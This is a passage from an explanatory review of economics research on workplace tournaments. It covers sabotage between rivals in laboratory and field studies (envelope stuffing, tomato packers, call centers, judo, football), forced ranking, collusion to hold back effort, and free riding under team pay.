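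Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, shows that sabotage can make a promotion a lottery when three or more contestants know each other well. Suppose a worker's costs depend only on the total amount of sabotage, and each unit does the same damage whoever the victim is. If one rival is more likely to win than another, the worker can improve their own chances at no extra cost by shifting sabotage from the weaker rival to the stronger one. When every worker sabotages every rival, this shifting stops only once all of them are equally likely to win.

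Sabotage can equalize workers' chances of winning even when their abilities differ greatly. In one of Münster's examples, two able workers compete with a third whose costs of effort and sabotage are up to 2.5 times theirs, and each of the three can still have a one-in-three chance. The able workers produce more but lose the extra output to sabotage. If one worker is far better than everyone else, however, the others direct all their sabotage at that person and still cannot make the chances equal.

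Exactly equal odds of winning also require each act of sabotage to do the same damage, however much the victim has already suffered. Chen's model does not assume this, so the odds need not become equal. Both models still imply that the winner of a promotion contest may not be the best candidate.

The most able workers may not compete for promotion if they have good alternatives, because they can gain less from competing than weaker colleagues do. In Münster's model, a worker who finds effort half as burdensome can end up making twice as much of it, bearing twice the total burden, for the same chance of promotion. If the most able stay out, the firm will promote someone less able. It could pay everyone more to take part, but the weaker workers would then receive more than they needed to join.

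Workers who do enter may try not to stand out. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe models of multi-round contests in which an early lead attracts sabotage later, so contestants hold back at the start. An employer can reduce this problem by keeping interim standings secret or by keeping the contestants apart. Münster points out that people who rarely work together don't know who their strongest rival is, so separating them improves promotion decisions as well as protecting output.

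Besides able workers, Münster considers workers who attract sabotage because they are easy to harm, such as new employees who depend on colleagues for information. They suffer more sabotage and are less likely to be promoted, so the contest favors those who can withstand attack. He connects both kinds of victim to research on workplace bullying. Some studies found that victims were more conscientious than other employees, and others found that they were less assertive. That research did not test whether the bullies were competing for promotion, and bullying has other explanations, such as resentment of people who break a group's norms.

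Giving a prize to everyone except the person in last place can protect the ablest workers from sabotage. Workers then mainly need to make sure that someone else finishes last, and the weakest colleague is the easiest to keep there. Huang and colleagues show that, under certain conditions on luck and the size of the prizes, contestants direct their sabotage at weaker rivals, which makes the strongest more likely to finish at the top.

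## How much sabotage has been measured among people?

People who sabotage their colleagues usually hide it, so it is hard to tell from firms' records how often it happens. Researchers have set up contests and workplaces where they can observe it, or counted fouls and penalties in sport. Their results support Lazear's prediction that people sabotage more when winning pays more, although most people do much less of it than would maximize their pay. Sabotage has done the most harm in experiments where colleagues rated one another's work.

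### Effort and sabotage in a laboratory contest

Harbring and Irlenbusch tested their three-agent model on 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt. Each group of four had one principal and three agents and stayed together for 30 rounds. In every round, the principal chose a total wage bill of 300 or 600 and a prize spread between 0 and 192. The agents then chose their effort and sabotage. The baseline instructions avoided loaded words by describing these choices only as two numbers, A and B.

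Effort and sabotage both rose with the spread, but less than half as steeply as the model predicted. Each extra unit of spread added 0.110 units of effort (0.292 predicted) and 0.041 units of sabotage (0.083 predicted). Because each agent had two rivals, their combined sabotage cancelled most of the agent's extra effort. Output per agent rose by only 0.030 per unit of spread, about a quarter of the predicted 0.125.

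Agents also added only 2.7 units of effort for every unit of sabotage, instead of the predicted 3.5. At that rate, a wider spread would start to reduce output once each agent had three rivals, instead of the four in the model. This assumes that people behave the same way in larger groups. Harbring and Irlenbusch had found in earlier experiments that group size made virtually no difference.

The table shows averages per agent in the baseline and in two other versions of the experiment. In one, the instructions described a workplace and used the word "sabotage". In the other, the group could exchange messages.

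| Version | Pay | Effort | Sabotage | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Flat | 24.9 | 5.7 | 13.6 |
| Baseline | Tournament | 37.9 | 11.0 | 16.0 |
| Sabotage named | Flat | 22.2 | 2.3 | 17.6 |
| Sabotage named | Tournament | 39.4 | 9.9 | 19.6 |
| Messages allowed | Flat | 35.5 | 1.4 | 32.6 |
| Messages allowed | Tournament | 46.8 | 8.2 | 30.4 |

The model predicts no effort and no sabotage under flat pay, since both cost the agent something and neither affects pay. But the students in the baseline did a fair amount of both. Under rank pay, effort was 13 units higher, but sabotage was almost twice as high, so output was only 2.4 units higher.

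A higher wage bill raised effort by about 9 units whatever the spread, but had no detectable effect on sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch interpret the extra effort as reciprocity towards a generous principal. Working harder also improves an agent's own chance of winning, whereas giving up sabotage would help the principal but reduce that chance. On average, the higher wage bill cost the principal 90 and produced extra output worth only about 71.

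### Do naming and talking reduce sabotage?

In the version that named sabotage, the instructions described an "employer" and "employees" who chose levels of "work" and "sabotage." Average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1. Most of the drop came under flat pay, where sabotage brought no gain. In tournaments it fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Harbring and Irlenbusch suggest their result may explain why company codes of conduct say so much about uncooperative behavior. Judging by their figures, though, such language may have less effect when people are competing for a prize. Since all the labels changed together, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the word "sabotage."

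Communication made a much larger difference. When the principal and agents could send messages that the whole group could read, average sabotage fell to 4.4 and average output more than doubled, from 15.4 to 34.7. Many groups settled on high flat wages in return for hard work. Principals chose flat pay 60% of the time, up from 29% in the baseline. Flat pay with communication produced twice as much output as tournaments without it. Part of that gain came from higher wages, but principals and agents both earned more than in the baseline.

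The effect of communication on effort and sabotage disappeared in the last round, when the students no longer had any future cooperation to protect. Communication may therefore have less effect among colleagues who expect to stop working together soon.

Principals also chose tournaments less often when agents could sabotage each other. They chose one 59% of the time in the baseline, where sabotage was possible, and about 85% of the time in groups where it was not. In the latter groups, they most often chose the widest spread and the lower wage bill. Harbring and Irlenbusch describe a similar result by Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and David Huffman, who let each of two agents destroy the other's entire output. Principals in that experiment chose smaller spreads when sabotage was possible, which is consistent with Lazear's argument for pay compression.

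### Stuffing envelopes

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, gave 160 students a real task, which is very different from choosing a number on a screen, and let them misreport each other's results. In groups of eight, the students spent 30 minutes printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and stuffing them. They then counted the envelopes in everyone else's box and rated the quality of one envelope from each on a scale from 0 to 1. Because they assessed each rival separately, they could harm some more than others, as real saboteurs usually do.

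Under the piece rate, students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. In the tournament, the best performer in each group also received a $25 prize. In one version of the tournament, only a supervisor's count and rating determined pay, so students had nothing to gain by misreporting. In the other, the students' reports counted as much as the supervisor's. Carpenter and colleagues hired a postal worker to judge all the envelopes impartially.

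| Scheme | Envelopes completed | Quality-adjusted count by the postal worker | Quality-adjusted count by colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Tournament, supervisor decides | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Tournament, colleagues' reports count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When the supervisor decided, the prize raised output by 1.125 envelopes per person, a marginally statistically significant increase. When colleagues' reports counted, students completed 2.475 fewer envelopes each than in the other tournament, and also fewer than under the piece rate. This drop is in envelopes actually completed, so it is in addition to any false reporting.

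Carpenter and colleagues attribute the drop to expected sabotage. A student who thinks others will misreport the results has less reason to work hard. In the exit survey, 88% of all students said they expected others to report their output correctly, but only 60% of those in the tournament where those reports counted said this. Students who expected honest reports produced 4.7 more quality-adjusted envelopes than the others. Once the analysis controlled for these expectations, that tournament no longer had a negative effect on output.

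This explanation is plausible but not proven. Carpenter and colleagues asked about expectations only at the end and did not vary them at random. Careless workers may also have been more suspicious, or students may have used distrust as an excuse for a poor result. These figures come from the working paper. The published version, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), reaches the same conclusions.

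The students' fears were justified. When colleagues' reports helped decide who won, fewer than half of the counts were correct, compared with almost 80% under the piece rate. Students were especially likely to undercount rivals who had produced more than they had. On average, they reported a rival's lead of four envelopes as three. They also rated an equally productive rival's quality about 0.19 too low. Reporting zero for everyone else was the surest way to win, but only nine of about 280 counts were zero.

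Some of the false reporting may not have been motivated by money. Even when only the supervisor's judgment mattered, students in the tournament credited each other with almost one quality-adjusted envelope too few, though this result was marginally significant. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that an emotional reaction to competition was the reason.

Even without sabotage, the prize was an expensive way to get more work done. It led a group of eight to produce about 9.4 more quality-adjusted envelopes, for which the employer paid the $25 prize and $9.40 in piece rates. Each extra envelope therefore cost about $3.70, compared with the usual $1.

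### Vegetable packers in India

Dugar and Kamei (2025), in *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, repeated this kind of test with experienced workers and also asked whether people choose their pay scheme to avoid sabotage. They had 630 vegetable packers in rural West Bengal compete in groups of three, packing tomatoes for three minutes at a time. A packer's score was the number of tomatoes multiplied by a quality rating. The winner earned 600, 800 or 1,000 rupees and each loser 400, 300 or 200 respectively, so a group always received 1,400 rupees. Local packers typically earned 200 to 500 rupees a day.

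In some sessions, an outside expert scored each packer's work. In others, the packer's two rivals scored it, and the expert secretly scored it too. Dugar and Kamei measured sabotage as the gap between the expert's score and the rivals' score.

Widening the spread from 200 to 800 rupees raised the average score from 73 to 87 when the expert did the scoring. When rivals scored instead, the true score barely changed, from 72 to 74, but the score the rivals gave fell from 66 to 51. Sabotage, the gap between those two scores, therefore grew from about 6 points to 23. Most of it came from low ratings for quality rather than false counts.

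The packers also packed more tomatoes, but less carefully, when the spread was wide and rivals did the scoring. Quality did not fall when the expert scored the work. Packers may have seen little point in packing carefully if they expected rivals to rate their work low anyway. This would be a version of the expected sabotage that Carpenter and colleagues described.

After trying two of the three schemes, each packer chose one of those two for a final round. When the expert did the scoring, all but one of the 270 packers chose the wider spread. When rivals did the scoring, 91% preferred a spread of 200 rupees to one of 800, and 77% preferred 500 to 800, but only 43% preferred 200 to 500. Packers whose rivals had marked them down more heavily under the wider spread were more likely to choose the narrower one.

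The preference for wide spreads under the expert is surprising, since those spreads required more work for the same average pay. Dugar and Kamei think people enjoy winning for its own sake. If they are right, the packers later moved to narrower spreads because they feared sabotage, not because they disliked competition or inequality.

Many packers were willing to give up money to avoid sabotage. In an additional test, they chose between two pay schemes. One paid the winner 1,250 rupees and each loser 250, for a group total of 1,750. The other paid the winner 450 rupees and each loser 300, for a group total of 1,050. The second scheme was the choice of 60% of the packers.

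The evidence on spreads is stronger than the comparison between experts and rivals. Each packer worked under two different spreads on the same day, with the order reversed for half of them. But the sessions with expert scoring took place in different villages, at least six months after most of those with rival scoring. Average sabotage at a spread of 500 rupees also varied, from 23 points among packers whose other spread was 200 to 12 among those whose other spread was 800.

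False ratings also changed who came first. In roughly 30% to 40% of groups, rivals' scores produced a different ranking from the expert's. An unfair result can also reduce effort after the contest. *After the Tournament* (McGee and McGee, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which some contests were decided at random and everyone later earned a piece rate. In that later work, participants who had lost at random but would have won on output made 13% less effort than the average loser. The reaction seemed to fade when more rounds of work followed.

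### Sabotage in a call center

The students and packers knew that others would judge their work. In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016) observed 81 people in Chicago who believed they had taken an ordinary one-day job raising money for a charity by telephone. Their call list mixed past donors, who pledged on about 7% of calls, with strangers, who pledged on 0.6%. Callers had to work through the list in order, record the result of each call and pass the list on to the next shift.

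A caller could save time by skipping an unpromising call to a stranger and marking it "no answer," which left the call to a colleague. Flory and colleagues counted this as sabotage and detected it by comparing the lists with the telephone records. Under flat pay of $12 an hour, 31% of callers did it at least once. Under rank pay, 63% did. Those callers earned $8 an hour, plus another $8 if they raised more than the rival who would receive their list.

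Only 16 callers worked under each scheme, so these percentages represent 5 and 10 people. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The motive is also uncertain, because marking "no answer" is an easy way to avoid a tedious call even when there is no rival to harm. Callers could also skip a stranger and mark the number as disconnected, which spared the next caller. The share who did this rose just as much under rank pay, from 31% to 69%. The clearest result is that the share of callers who made either kind of false report rose from 50% to 94%.

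Callers could do the most damage by crossing off past donors without calling them, so that the rival could not ask them for money. This took only a tick in a box, and callers had no reason to think anyone would check. Yet they did it in only 0.6% of the cases in which they had not reached a past donor, and no more often under rank pay. Flory and colleagues conclude that moral considerations hold people back even when sabotage is easy and profitable.

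In a third group, Flory and colleagues kept the $8 prize but unexpectedly raised basic pay to $16 an hour. The share of callers who made any false report fell to 69%, and this group raised more money than those on flat pay. Sabotage fell from 63% to about 47%, but a drop of that size could easily have been due to chance. Harbring and Irlenbusch's students also worked harder for higher wages, but sabotaged each other just as much.

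When Flory and colleagues offered another 17 people a choice between flat pay and rank pay, only one chose rank pay. This is consistent with the packers' enthusiasm for wide spreads under expert scoring, since the packers could choose only between two tournaments. The few days' delay in paying the callers' prize may also have put people off.

Refusing to help a colleague is even harder to observe than a false report. Drago and Garvey's survey linked strong promotion incentives to less helping, but it measured helping by asking workers how willing others in their group were to help. Harbring and Irlenbusch point out that company culture or personal sympathies could have influenced these answers. The survey therefore supports the theory but cannot show how much help rank pay discourages.

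### Judo and football

Sport offers thousands of contests with real prizes and detailed records, but researchers have to decide which actions count as sabotage. Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012), in another paper called *Sabotage in Tournaments*, measured it by the penalties that judo referees give for offenses such as bending back an opponent's finger or fighting too defensively. Until 2009, a fighter's first penalty gave the opponent a small score. From that year, it brought only a warning, so a fighter could commit one act of sabotage without giving the opponent a score. The prize for winning did not change.

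Balafoutas and colleagues compared 1,422 fights at the 2007 and 2009 world championships. The share of fighters with no penalty fell from 66.3% to 42.3%, and the average number of penalties per fighter rose from 0.46 to 0.99. Penalties had been falling before the change, so a long-term trend does not explain the increase. Fighters drew more penalties against highly ranked opponents, which fits the theory that the strongest contestants attract the most sabotage, but the relationship was weak.

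The share of fighters with two or more penalties also rose, from 10% to 30%, although a second penalty was punished as heavily as before. Balafoutas and colleagues think fighters began using illegal defenses earlier and then continued. Alternatively, referees may have given the first penalty more readily once it was only a warning. The new rules also abolished the smallest score for a throw or hold, which may have changed how people fought. These results are good evidence that fighters responded to the new rules, but weaker evidence of how much more sabotage they committed.

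Football leagues raised the reward for a win from two points to three, which allowed researchers to test the effect of a larger prize. Harbring and Irlenbusch describe a study by Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta, who compared league matches with matches the same teams played in another competition, where the rewards did not change. The larger reward tended to increase both attacking play, measured by forwards and shots, and sabotage, measured by defenders and yellow cards. Carpenter and colleagues note that the net effect on scoring was zero. In *The effect of incentives on sabotage*, del Corral, Prieto-Rodriguez and Simmons (2010) found that the same change in Spain had effects consistent with Lazear's theory.

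In *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants*, Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues analyzed 765 matches in Germany's top soccer league. Underdogs, as judged by betting odds, committed a larger share of the fouls, while favorites made a larger share of the successful tackles. This fits the idea that people turn to sabotage when they are unlikely to win by ability. But weaker teams may also foul more because they spend more time defending.

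These measures are rough because a foul can be a mistimed tackle and adding a defender is a legitimate tactic. Football also differs from a promotion contest because the whole team benefits from a foul, while the player who commits it risks being sent off. The judo study avoids this second problem because each fighter competes alone.

### What happens under forced ranking?

Harbring and Irlenbusch cite a 1999 estimate that a quarter of the 500 largest American companies linked part of employees' pay to relative evaluation, such as forced ranking. The estimate is more than 25 years old and covers any kind of relative evaluation, so it gives little idea of how common forced ranking is today.

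*Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (Berger, Harbring and Sliwka, 2013) tested the practice in a laboratory. Supervisors rated workers on a real task, and the ratings determined each worker's bonus. Some supervisors could give any ratings, while others had to give a fixed mix of high and low grades. Productivity was about 6% to 12% higher under the fixed mix. A likely reason is that supervisors who can rate everyone highly often do, which leaves workers with little to gain from extra effort.

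The benefit of forced ranking was less clear among people who had already worked under ratings that supervisors chose freely, as employees often have when their firm introduces forced ranking. When workers could easily sabotage each other, forced ranking did more harm than good. Loberg, Nueesch and Foege (2021) knew of no other study that had compared the two systems, so this evidence comes from a single experiment.

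Evidence from inside companies consists mainly of employees' accounts, such as the Microsoft engineer's story of open sabotage and withheld information. Flory and colleagues also mention press criticism of Amazon, where employees reportedly felt that co-workers were sabotaging them. Such accounts are consistent with the theory, but they do not show whether people would have acted differently under another pay scheme.

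According to Flory and colleagues, Microsoft abolished its ranking system after heavy criticism of the hostile atmosphere it had created. A company may drop a policy because it damages morale or attracts bad publicity, even if sabotage is rare. The decision is therefore better evidence of the system's unpopularity than of how much sabotage it caused.

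## When do rivals agree to hold back?

Rivals for a fixed prize can agree to slow down together instead of sabotaging each other, saving themselves effort at the employer's expense. Zhijun Chen's *Divide and Conquer* (2005) credits Mookherjee's *Optimal Incentive Schemes with Many Agents* (1984) with pointing out this weakness of tournaments.

### A pact in numbers

The two-worker example, with prizes of 94.3 and 5.7, shows what the workers stand to gain and why one of them might cheat.

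| What the workers do | Net gain of worker A | Net gain of worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete at an effort of 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Both do nothing | 50 | 50 |
| A makes an effort of 32.6, B does nothing | 67.9 | 21.5 |

A's best reply to an idle rival is an effort of 32.6, which costs only 10.6 and wins about 82% of the time. In a single round, both workers would therefore break the pact and end up competing at an effort of 50. Fleckinger and colleagues describe relative pay as a prisoner's dilemma because both workers would be better off if they both stayed idle, but neither can trust the other to do so.

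Repeated rounds make a threat possible. Suppose the workers agree that after any breach they will compete at 50 for good, and that each gives the next round a weight of δ compared with the current one. Keeping the pact is worthwhile if

50 ≥ (1 − δ) × 67.9 + δ × 25, which gives δ ≥ 17.9/42.9 ≈ 0.42.

The weight workers give the future reflects both their patience and the chance of another round. Workers who care as much about the future as the present would keep the pact even if each round had a 58% chance of being the last. Most people in steady jobs should easily give the future enough weight to keep it.

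Two workers who produced nothing would soon attract attention, so a real pact would probably be more modest. If both make an effort of 25, each gains 43.75, and cheating is so much less tempting that a weight of about 0.21 is enough to sustain the pact. A modest slowdown is also hard for the employer to recognize because it looks just like a slump, and rank pay is designed not to change in a slump.

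The threat works only if workers can see each other's effort. Output is a poor guide to effort, because a rival who comes first may just have been lucky. If B cannot tell whether A has cheated, A can take the extra 17.9 in every round.

Workers who cannot see each other's effort could instead agree to share the winnings. If the winner hands 44.3 to the loser, each ends up with 50 whoever wins, and neither has any reason to work. They then only need to trust the winner to pay. Fleckinger and colleagues model such deals as enforceable contracts, but treat this as shorthand for the trust that builds over repeated dealings.

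### Fruit pickers who slowed down for friends

The best field evidence comes from a British fruit farm that switched from relative pay to a piece rate halfway through the 2002 season. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social preferences and the response to incentives*, found that the average picker was at least 50% more productive under the piece rate.

The relative scheme was not a tournament, because pay depended on the ratio of a picker's output to the average and not on rank. The farm set the rate for each kilogram at

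target hourly pay / average kilograms picked per hour in that field that day.

The target was the minimum wage plus a constant. Suppose the target was £6 an hour and pickers averaged 8 kilograms an hour, so the rate was 75p a kilogram. If everyone doubled their pace, the rate would halve and the average picker would still earn £6 an hour. A picker who sped up alone would earn more but would lower the rate for everyone else.

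*Relative and Absolute Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2004), an earlier version of the study, reports that managers had chosen relative pay to cancel out the effects of weather and field conditions, and gave it up because they thought productivity was too low. The 142 pickers in the data all worked under both schemes, which lasted 54 days each. The farm announced the change on the day it took effect and kept the same tasks and management. The faster picking did not lower quality. Since no group stayed on relative pay, something else that changed in midseason could explain part of the productivity gain, although the analysis adjusted for many such factors.

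Self-interest alone cannot explain such a large difference. A selfish picker would hold back slightly under relative pay, because picking faster also raises the average the picker is measured against. In the study's model, this would reduce effort by only about 1% in a group of 40 identical workers. If the same workers cooperated fully, effort would fall to zero, because the group's total pay would not depend on how much it picked. The actual pickers were between these extremes, behaving as if they cared roughly twice as much about their own benefit as about everyone else's.

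Friendship may help explain why the pickers held back. Bandiera and colleagues asked the pickers who their friends were, and the mix of people in each field changed from day to day. Under relative pay, a picker worked more slowly when friends made up a larger share of the group, especially in small groups, but friends made no difference under the piece rate. If friends had slowed each other down just by chatting, the effect should have appeared under both schemes.

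Pickers held back for others only when they and their co-workers could monitor one another. Bandiera and colleagues therefore reject pure altruism as the motive, since purely altruistic pickers would also have slowed down unseen. The pattern fits a pact based on reciprocity or fear of retaliation, and Fleckinger and colleagues interpret it as enforced collusion. But Bandiera and colleagues did not observe an actual agreement, and the pickers may have had only an unspoken understanding that nobody should rush.

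The long-term fruit pickers in Pakistan also picked less under rank pay, but probably not because they had agreed to hold back. An agreement would have required even the fastest pickers to slow down, and they did not detectably do so.

### What happens when rivals can talk?

In laboratory experiments, researchers can control whether rivals are able to make a deal. In *The effect of communication in incentive systems*, Harbring (2006) let participants in a two-person contest exchange e-mails before choosing their effort. *Communication, cooperation and collusion in team tournaments* (Sutter and Strassmair, 2007) reports that these participants chose only about a quarter as much effort as those who could not communicate. A more limited form of communication was less effective, and with it participants cheated on each other more in the tournament than under team pay. With e-mail, cooperation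 was about equally stable under both.

Messages raised output in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, but the principal took part in those conversations. In Harbring's contest, the rivals could bargain only with each other.

Sutter and Strassmair studied contests between two teams of three and varied who could talk to whom. Their main experiment used 408 students. Members split their team's revenue equally, and the losing team paid the winners 90. Selfish players would have chosen an effort of 62.5.

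| Who could talk | Average effort |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 58.1 |
| Pairs of rivals only | 59.7 |
| All six together | 75.8 |
| Each student chose between own team and everyone | 81.3 |
| Teammates only | 89.3 |

Adding rivals to a team's conversation cut effort from 89 to 76. Conversations between pairs of rivals had no effect, perhaps because a pair could not bind the other four players. The students mostly used these conversations to complain about their own teammates.

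This is weaker evidence of harmful collusion than it seems. The students kept the revenue from their work, so the best effort for all six together was 75, above the level predicted for selfish players. When Sutter and Strassmair changed the numbers so that the players as a group would gain by cutting effort from 42.6 to 29, players who could all talk to one another averaged 44.0, and those who could not talk at all averaged 46.8. Their effort was lower only in the first half of the experiment.

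In the chat records, proposals to take turns winning were associated with lower effort. When students could choose whether to message teammates or the other team, effort averaged 70.0 if the two teams had agreed on a joint plan and 84.2 if they had not. But students messaged the other team in fewer than half of the rounds, and some suggested lying to it. Agreements between teammates to choose the same effort were more reliable. Students broke only about 10% of them, mostly in the tenth and last round. They kept cooperating until near the end, although in theory a known final round should prevent cooperation from the start, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, or therefore in the one before it, and so on.

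### How can an employer break up a pact?

A piece rate is the best-supported remedy, since output rose after the farm adopted it. In the two-worker example, a worker on a piece rate of 1 who cuts effort below 50 loses more pay than the extra rest is worth, whatever the rival does. But a piece rate again exposes workers to bad luck that affects everyone. Workers also still have one reason to hold back together, the fear that managers will lower the rate if output is high.

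An employer who wants to keep rank pay can make the pact harder to sustain. The table shows how several changes to the example affect the weight workers must give the next round. Average pay is 50 in every case.

| Change to the example | Weight needed on the next round |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42 |
| Prize spread raised from 88.6 to 120 | 0.38 |
| Three workers, one winner, spread still 88.6 | 0.49 |
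| Workers notice a breach only after two rounds | 0.65 |
| Four workers, paired at random each round | 0.68 |

A wider prize spread makes an agreement to hold back slightly easier to sustain, because it makes cheating more tempting but a return to competition even more unpleasant. Adding a third worker makes the agreement harder to sustain, because a cheat who beats two idle rivals wins a prize that each worker would otherwise have won only a third of the time. Workers in a large group also find it harder to monitor each other, which fits the finding that friends affected pickers more in small groups.

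Changing the groups helps because a cheat rarely meets the same victim again. But the figure of 0.68 depends on victims keeping quiet. If they warn the others, everyone can punish the cheat, and the benefit of changing the groups largely disappears.

Employers can undermine the pact more directly by making it harder for rivals to observe each other. Fleckinger and colleagues recommend that employers who use relative pay keep the competitors apart. Sutter and Strassmair give the example of Sony Music, whose labels competed for funds from headquarters. Headquarters had the labels' promotion departments hold their weekly telephone conferences at the same time. Sutter and Strassmair suggest that this may have been meant to stop the labels from coordinating, though there could be a more ordinary reason. Separation also has a drawback, since people who never see each other's work can hardly help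 with it.

Outside competitors can make it unprofitable for insiders to agree to hold back. Suppose the employer gives the winner's prize to an outsider whenever both insiders do badly. Two idle insiders would then each receive 5.7, far less than the 25 they get by competing. They could still agree to do just enough to keep the prize from going to an outsider. The employer also can't credibly threaten to choose an outsider if the job requires knowledge that only insiders have.

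Tying prizes to an absolute standard also helps deter workers from agreeing to hold back, but it can be expensive. In Fleckinger and colleagues' model, a worker earns a bonus only by succeeding when the colleague fails. Suppose that working costs 10 and raises the chance of success from 20% to 60%. If the colleague is working, a worker who also works raises the chance of a bonus from 8% to 24%, so a bonus of 62.5 is enough to motivate each of them. But if both stop working, each still has a 16% chance, so the bonus must reach 125 before they are better off working than idling together. In a pure tournament, each has a 50% chance whether both work or both idle, so no prize is large enough.

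The employer can prevent such pacts more cheaply by letting the prize fund rise and fall with output. In the two-worker example, the employer could pay out the whole value of what the pair produces and set the spread at 44.3. Each extra unit of effort then brings a worker 0.5 from the larger fund and 0.5 from the better chance of winning, so both still choose an effort of 50. They have no reason to agree to do less, because 50 is also the effort that maximizes their joint gain, and if both idled there would be nothing to share. However, a slump now reduces everyone's pay.

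Other proposals are meant to turn the workers against each other. An employer could reward a worker for reporting that a colleague is idle and fine the informer if the colleague then succeeds. Fleckinger and colleagues show that this can work in theory, but two workers could collude by vouching for each other.

A stranger way to prevent collusion is to favor one worker. Ishiguro (2004), in *Collusion and discrimination in organizations*, finds that the best contract that withstands collusion treats identical workers differently. Zhijun Chen reports that only the favored worker makes an effort under this contract. Chen's solution is to keep the favoritism secret. The employer draws lots to decide who will have the better odds when both workers do well, and tells only one of them the result. If that worker is the unlucky one, he can pretend to be the favorite and demand a larger share of the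 gains from colluding. The suspicion this creates makes a deal harder to reach, so both workers may work hard. The argument assumes that workers are very calculating, and secret lotteries over promotion might damage trust so much that the extra effort isn't worth it.

Fleckinger and colleagues argue that when coworkers see each other every day and expect to stay, it can be cheaper to reward the group than to base pay on relative performance. Workers paid as a group can threaten to stop working if a colleague slacks. Their ability to watch each other then helps keep effort up, whereas under relative pay it would help them enforce an agreement to hold back.

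## How serious is free riding under team pay and flat pay?

Team pay removes the motive for sabotage but encourages free riding. In theory, the loss of effort is large even in small teams. Studies of real workplaces suggest that the loss is often smaller, although few measure free riding directly.

### What does an equal share do to effort?

In the running example, a unit of output is worth 1 and a little more effort costs *e*/50 per unit. Now suppose that *n* workers pool their output and divide it equally. A worker who adds one unit to the pool gets back 1/*n* of it but bears the whole cost of producing it. The worker therefore stops when

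*e*/50 = 1/*n*, which gives *e* = 50/*n*.

This is a worker's best choice whether the others work hard or do nothing.

| Team size | Effort per worker | Output of the whole team | Net gain per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 18.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 9 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 4.75 |

Ten people who share output equally produce no more in total than one person working alone. Unequal shares do not help. If one of two workers gets 80% of the output and the other gets 20%, their efforts are 40 and 10, which still total 50. Their combined gain falls from 37.5 with equal shares to 33, because each extra unit of effort is harder for a worker who is already doing most of the work.

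### Why can no way of dividing the output solve the problem?

Holmstrom proved that if a team always divides exactly what it produces, no pay rule leads everyone to choose the efficient effort, not even one that cuts everyone's pay sharply when output falls short. His theorem assumes that workers do not mind risk, that output depends on effort alone, and that the team can see its total output but not who contributed what.

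The reason is easiest to see with two workers who each make an effort of 50 and together produce 100. If one reduces effort to 49, that worker saves effort worth 0.99, and output falls to 99. Nobody can tell which worker did this, so a pay rule that deters it must take at least 0.99 from each, or 1.98 in all. But a team that pays out everything it produces can cut total pay only by the fall in output, which is 1. With ten workers, the cuts would have to total at least 9.9.

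The theorem does not apply to some teams. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, points out that if the level of output reveals who slacked, the team can fine that person and give the money to the others. Identifying one person who did not slack is also enough, because the team can fine everyone else and give that person the money.

Teams whose members dislike risk have another way to deter free riding. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) describes a "massacre" contract that punishes everyone except one member, chosen by lottery, when output is too low. The team still pays out all its money, and members fear the lottery more than a guaranteed loss of the same average size, but few colleagues would agree to such a contract.

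### An outsider who keeps the output

Holmstrom's remedy was to stop requiring the team to divide all its output among its members. An outsider, such as the firm's owner, promises each worker a bonus if output reaches a target and keeps all the output if it falls short. If luck did not affect output, a target of 100 and a bonus of 50 each would be enough. If one worker puts in an effort of 50, the other can match it and gain 25, or do less and get nothing.

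This suggested a new reason for firms to have owners. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had argued in 1972 that firms exist so that somebody can monitor the members of a team. As VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains, Holmstrom showed that shareholders are useful even if they monitor nobody, because the team no longer has to share out all its profits. He concluded that firms with some separation between owners and workers have an advantage over partnerships.

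The remedy depends heavily on what workers expect of each other. If one worker does nothing, the other would need an effort of 100, at a cost of 100, to earn a bonus of 50. So when both are idle, neither has a reason to start. Unequal efforts can also persist. If one worker is sure to do only 30, the other must choose between an effort of 70, for a net gain of 1, and no bonus.

Bad luck makes the scheme more expensive and less reliable. If each worker's luck has a standard deviation of 25, as before, the team misses a target of 100 half the time even when both workers make an effort of 50. Each bonus must rise to about 88.6 to make that effort worthwhile. Even then, if each worker expects the other's effort to be below about 35, each does best by making even less effort than the other, and effort falls to about 1.

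The outside owner also gains when the team fails. With these bonuses, the owner pays out 177.2 for an average output of about 128 when the team succeeds, and keeps about 72 and pays nothing when it fails. If one worker idles while the other works, the owner is about 25 better off on average and the idle worker about 12 worse off, so both would gain if the owner secretly bribed the worker with 18 to idle. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argue that this temptation explains why firms rely more on supervision than on such schemes, even though supervision uses resources.

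### Can colleagues stop one another from slacking?

The calculation so far assumes that workers care only about money and effort. Kandel and Lazear (1992), in *Peer Pressure and Partnerships*, add guilt, shame and group norms. Suppose a worker feels guilt or shame equivalent to losing 0.5 in pay for every unit of effort below 50. A member of a two-person team then gains 0.5 in pay and avoids 0.5 in discomfort for each extra unit, which restores the efficient effort. In a team of ten, the discomfort would have to be 0.9 per unit.

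People can feel guilty about slacking when nobody is watching, but they feel shame only if colleagues notice and object. Team pay gives colleagues some reason to object, since in a pair, an extra unit from one member is worth 0.5 to the other. In a team of ten it is worth only 0.1 to each colleague, so people may also free ride by leaving others the unpleasant job of confronting a slacker. Kandel and Lazear use their model to explain why partnerships are common among people in similar occupations, who can presumably judge each other's work more easily.

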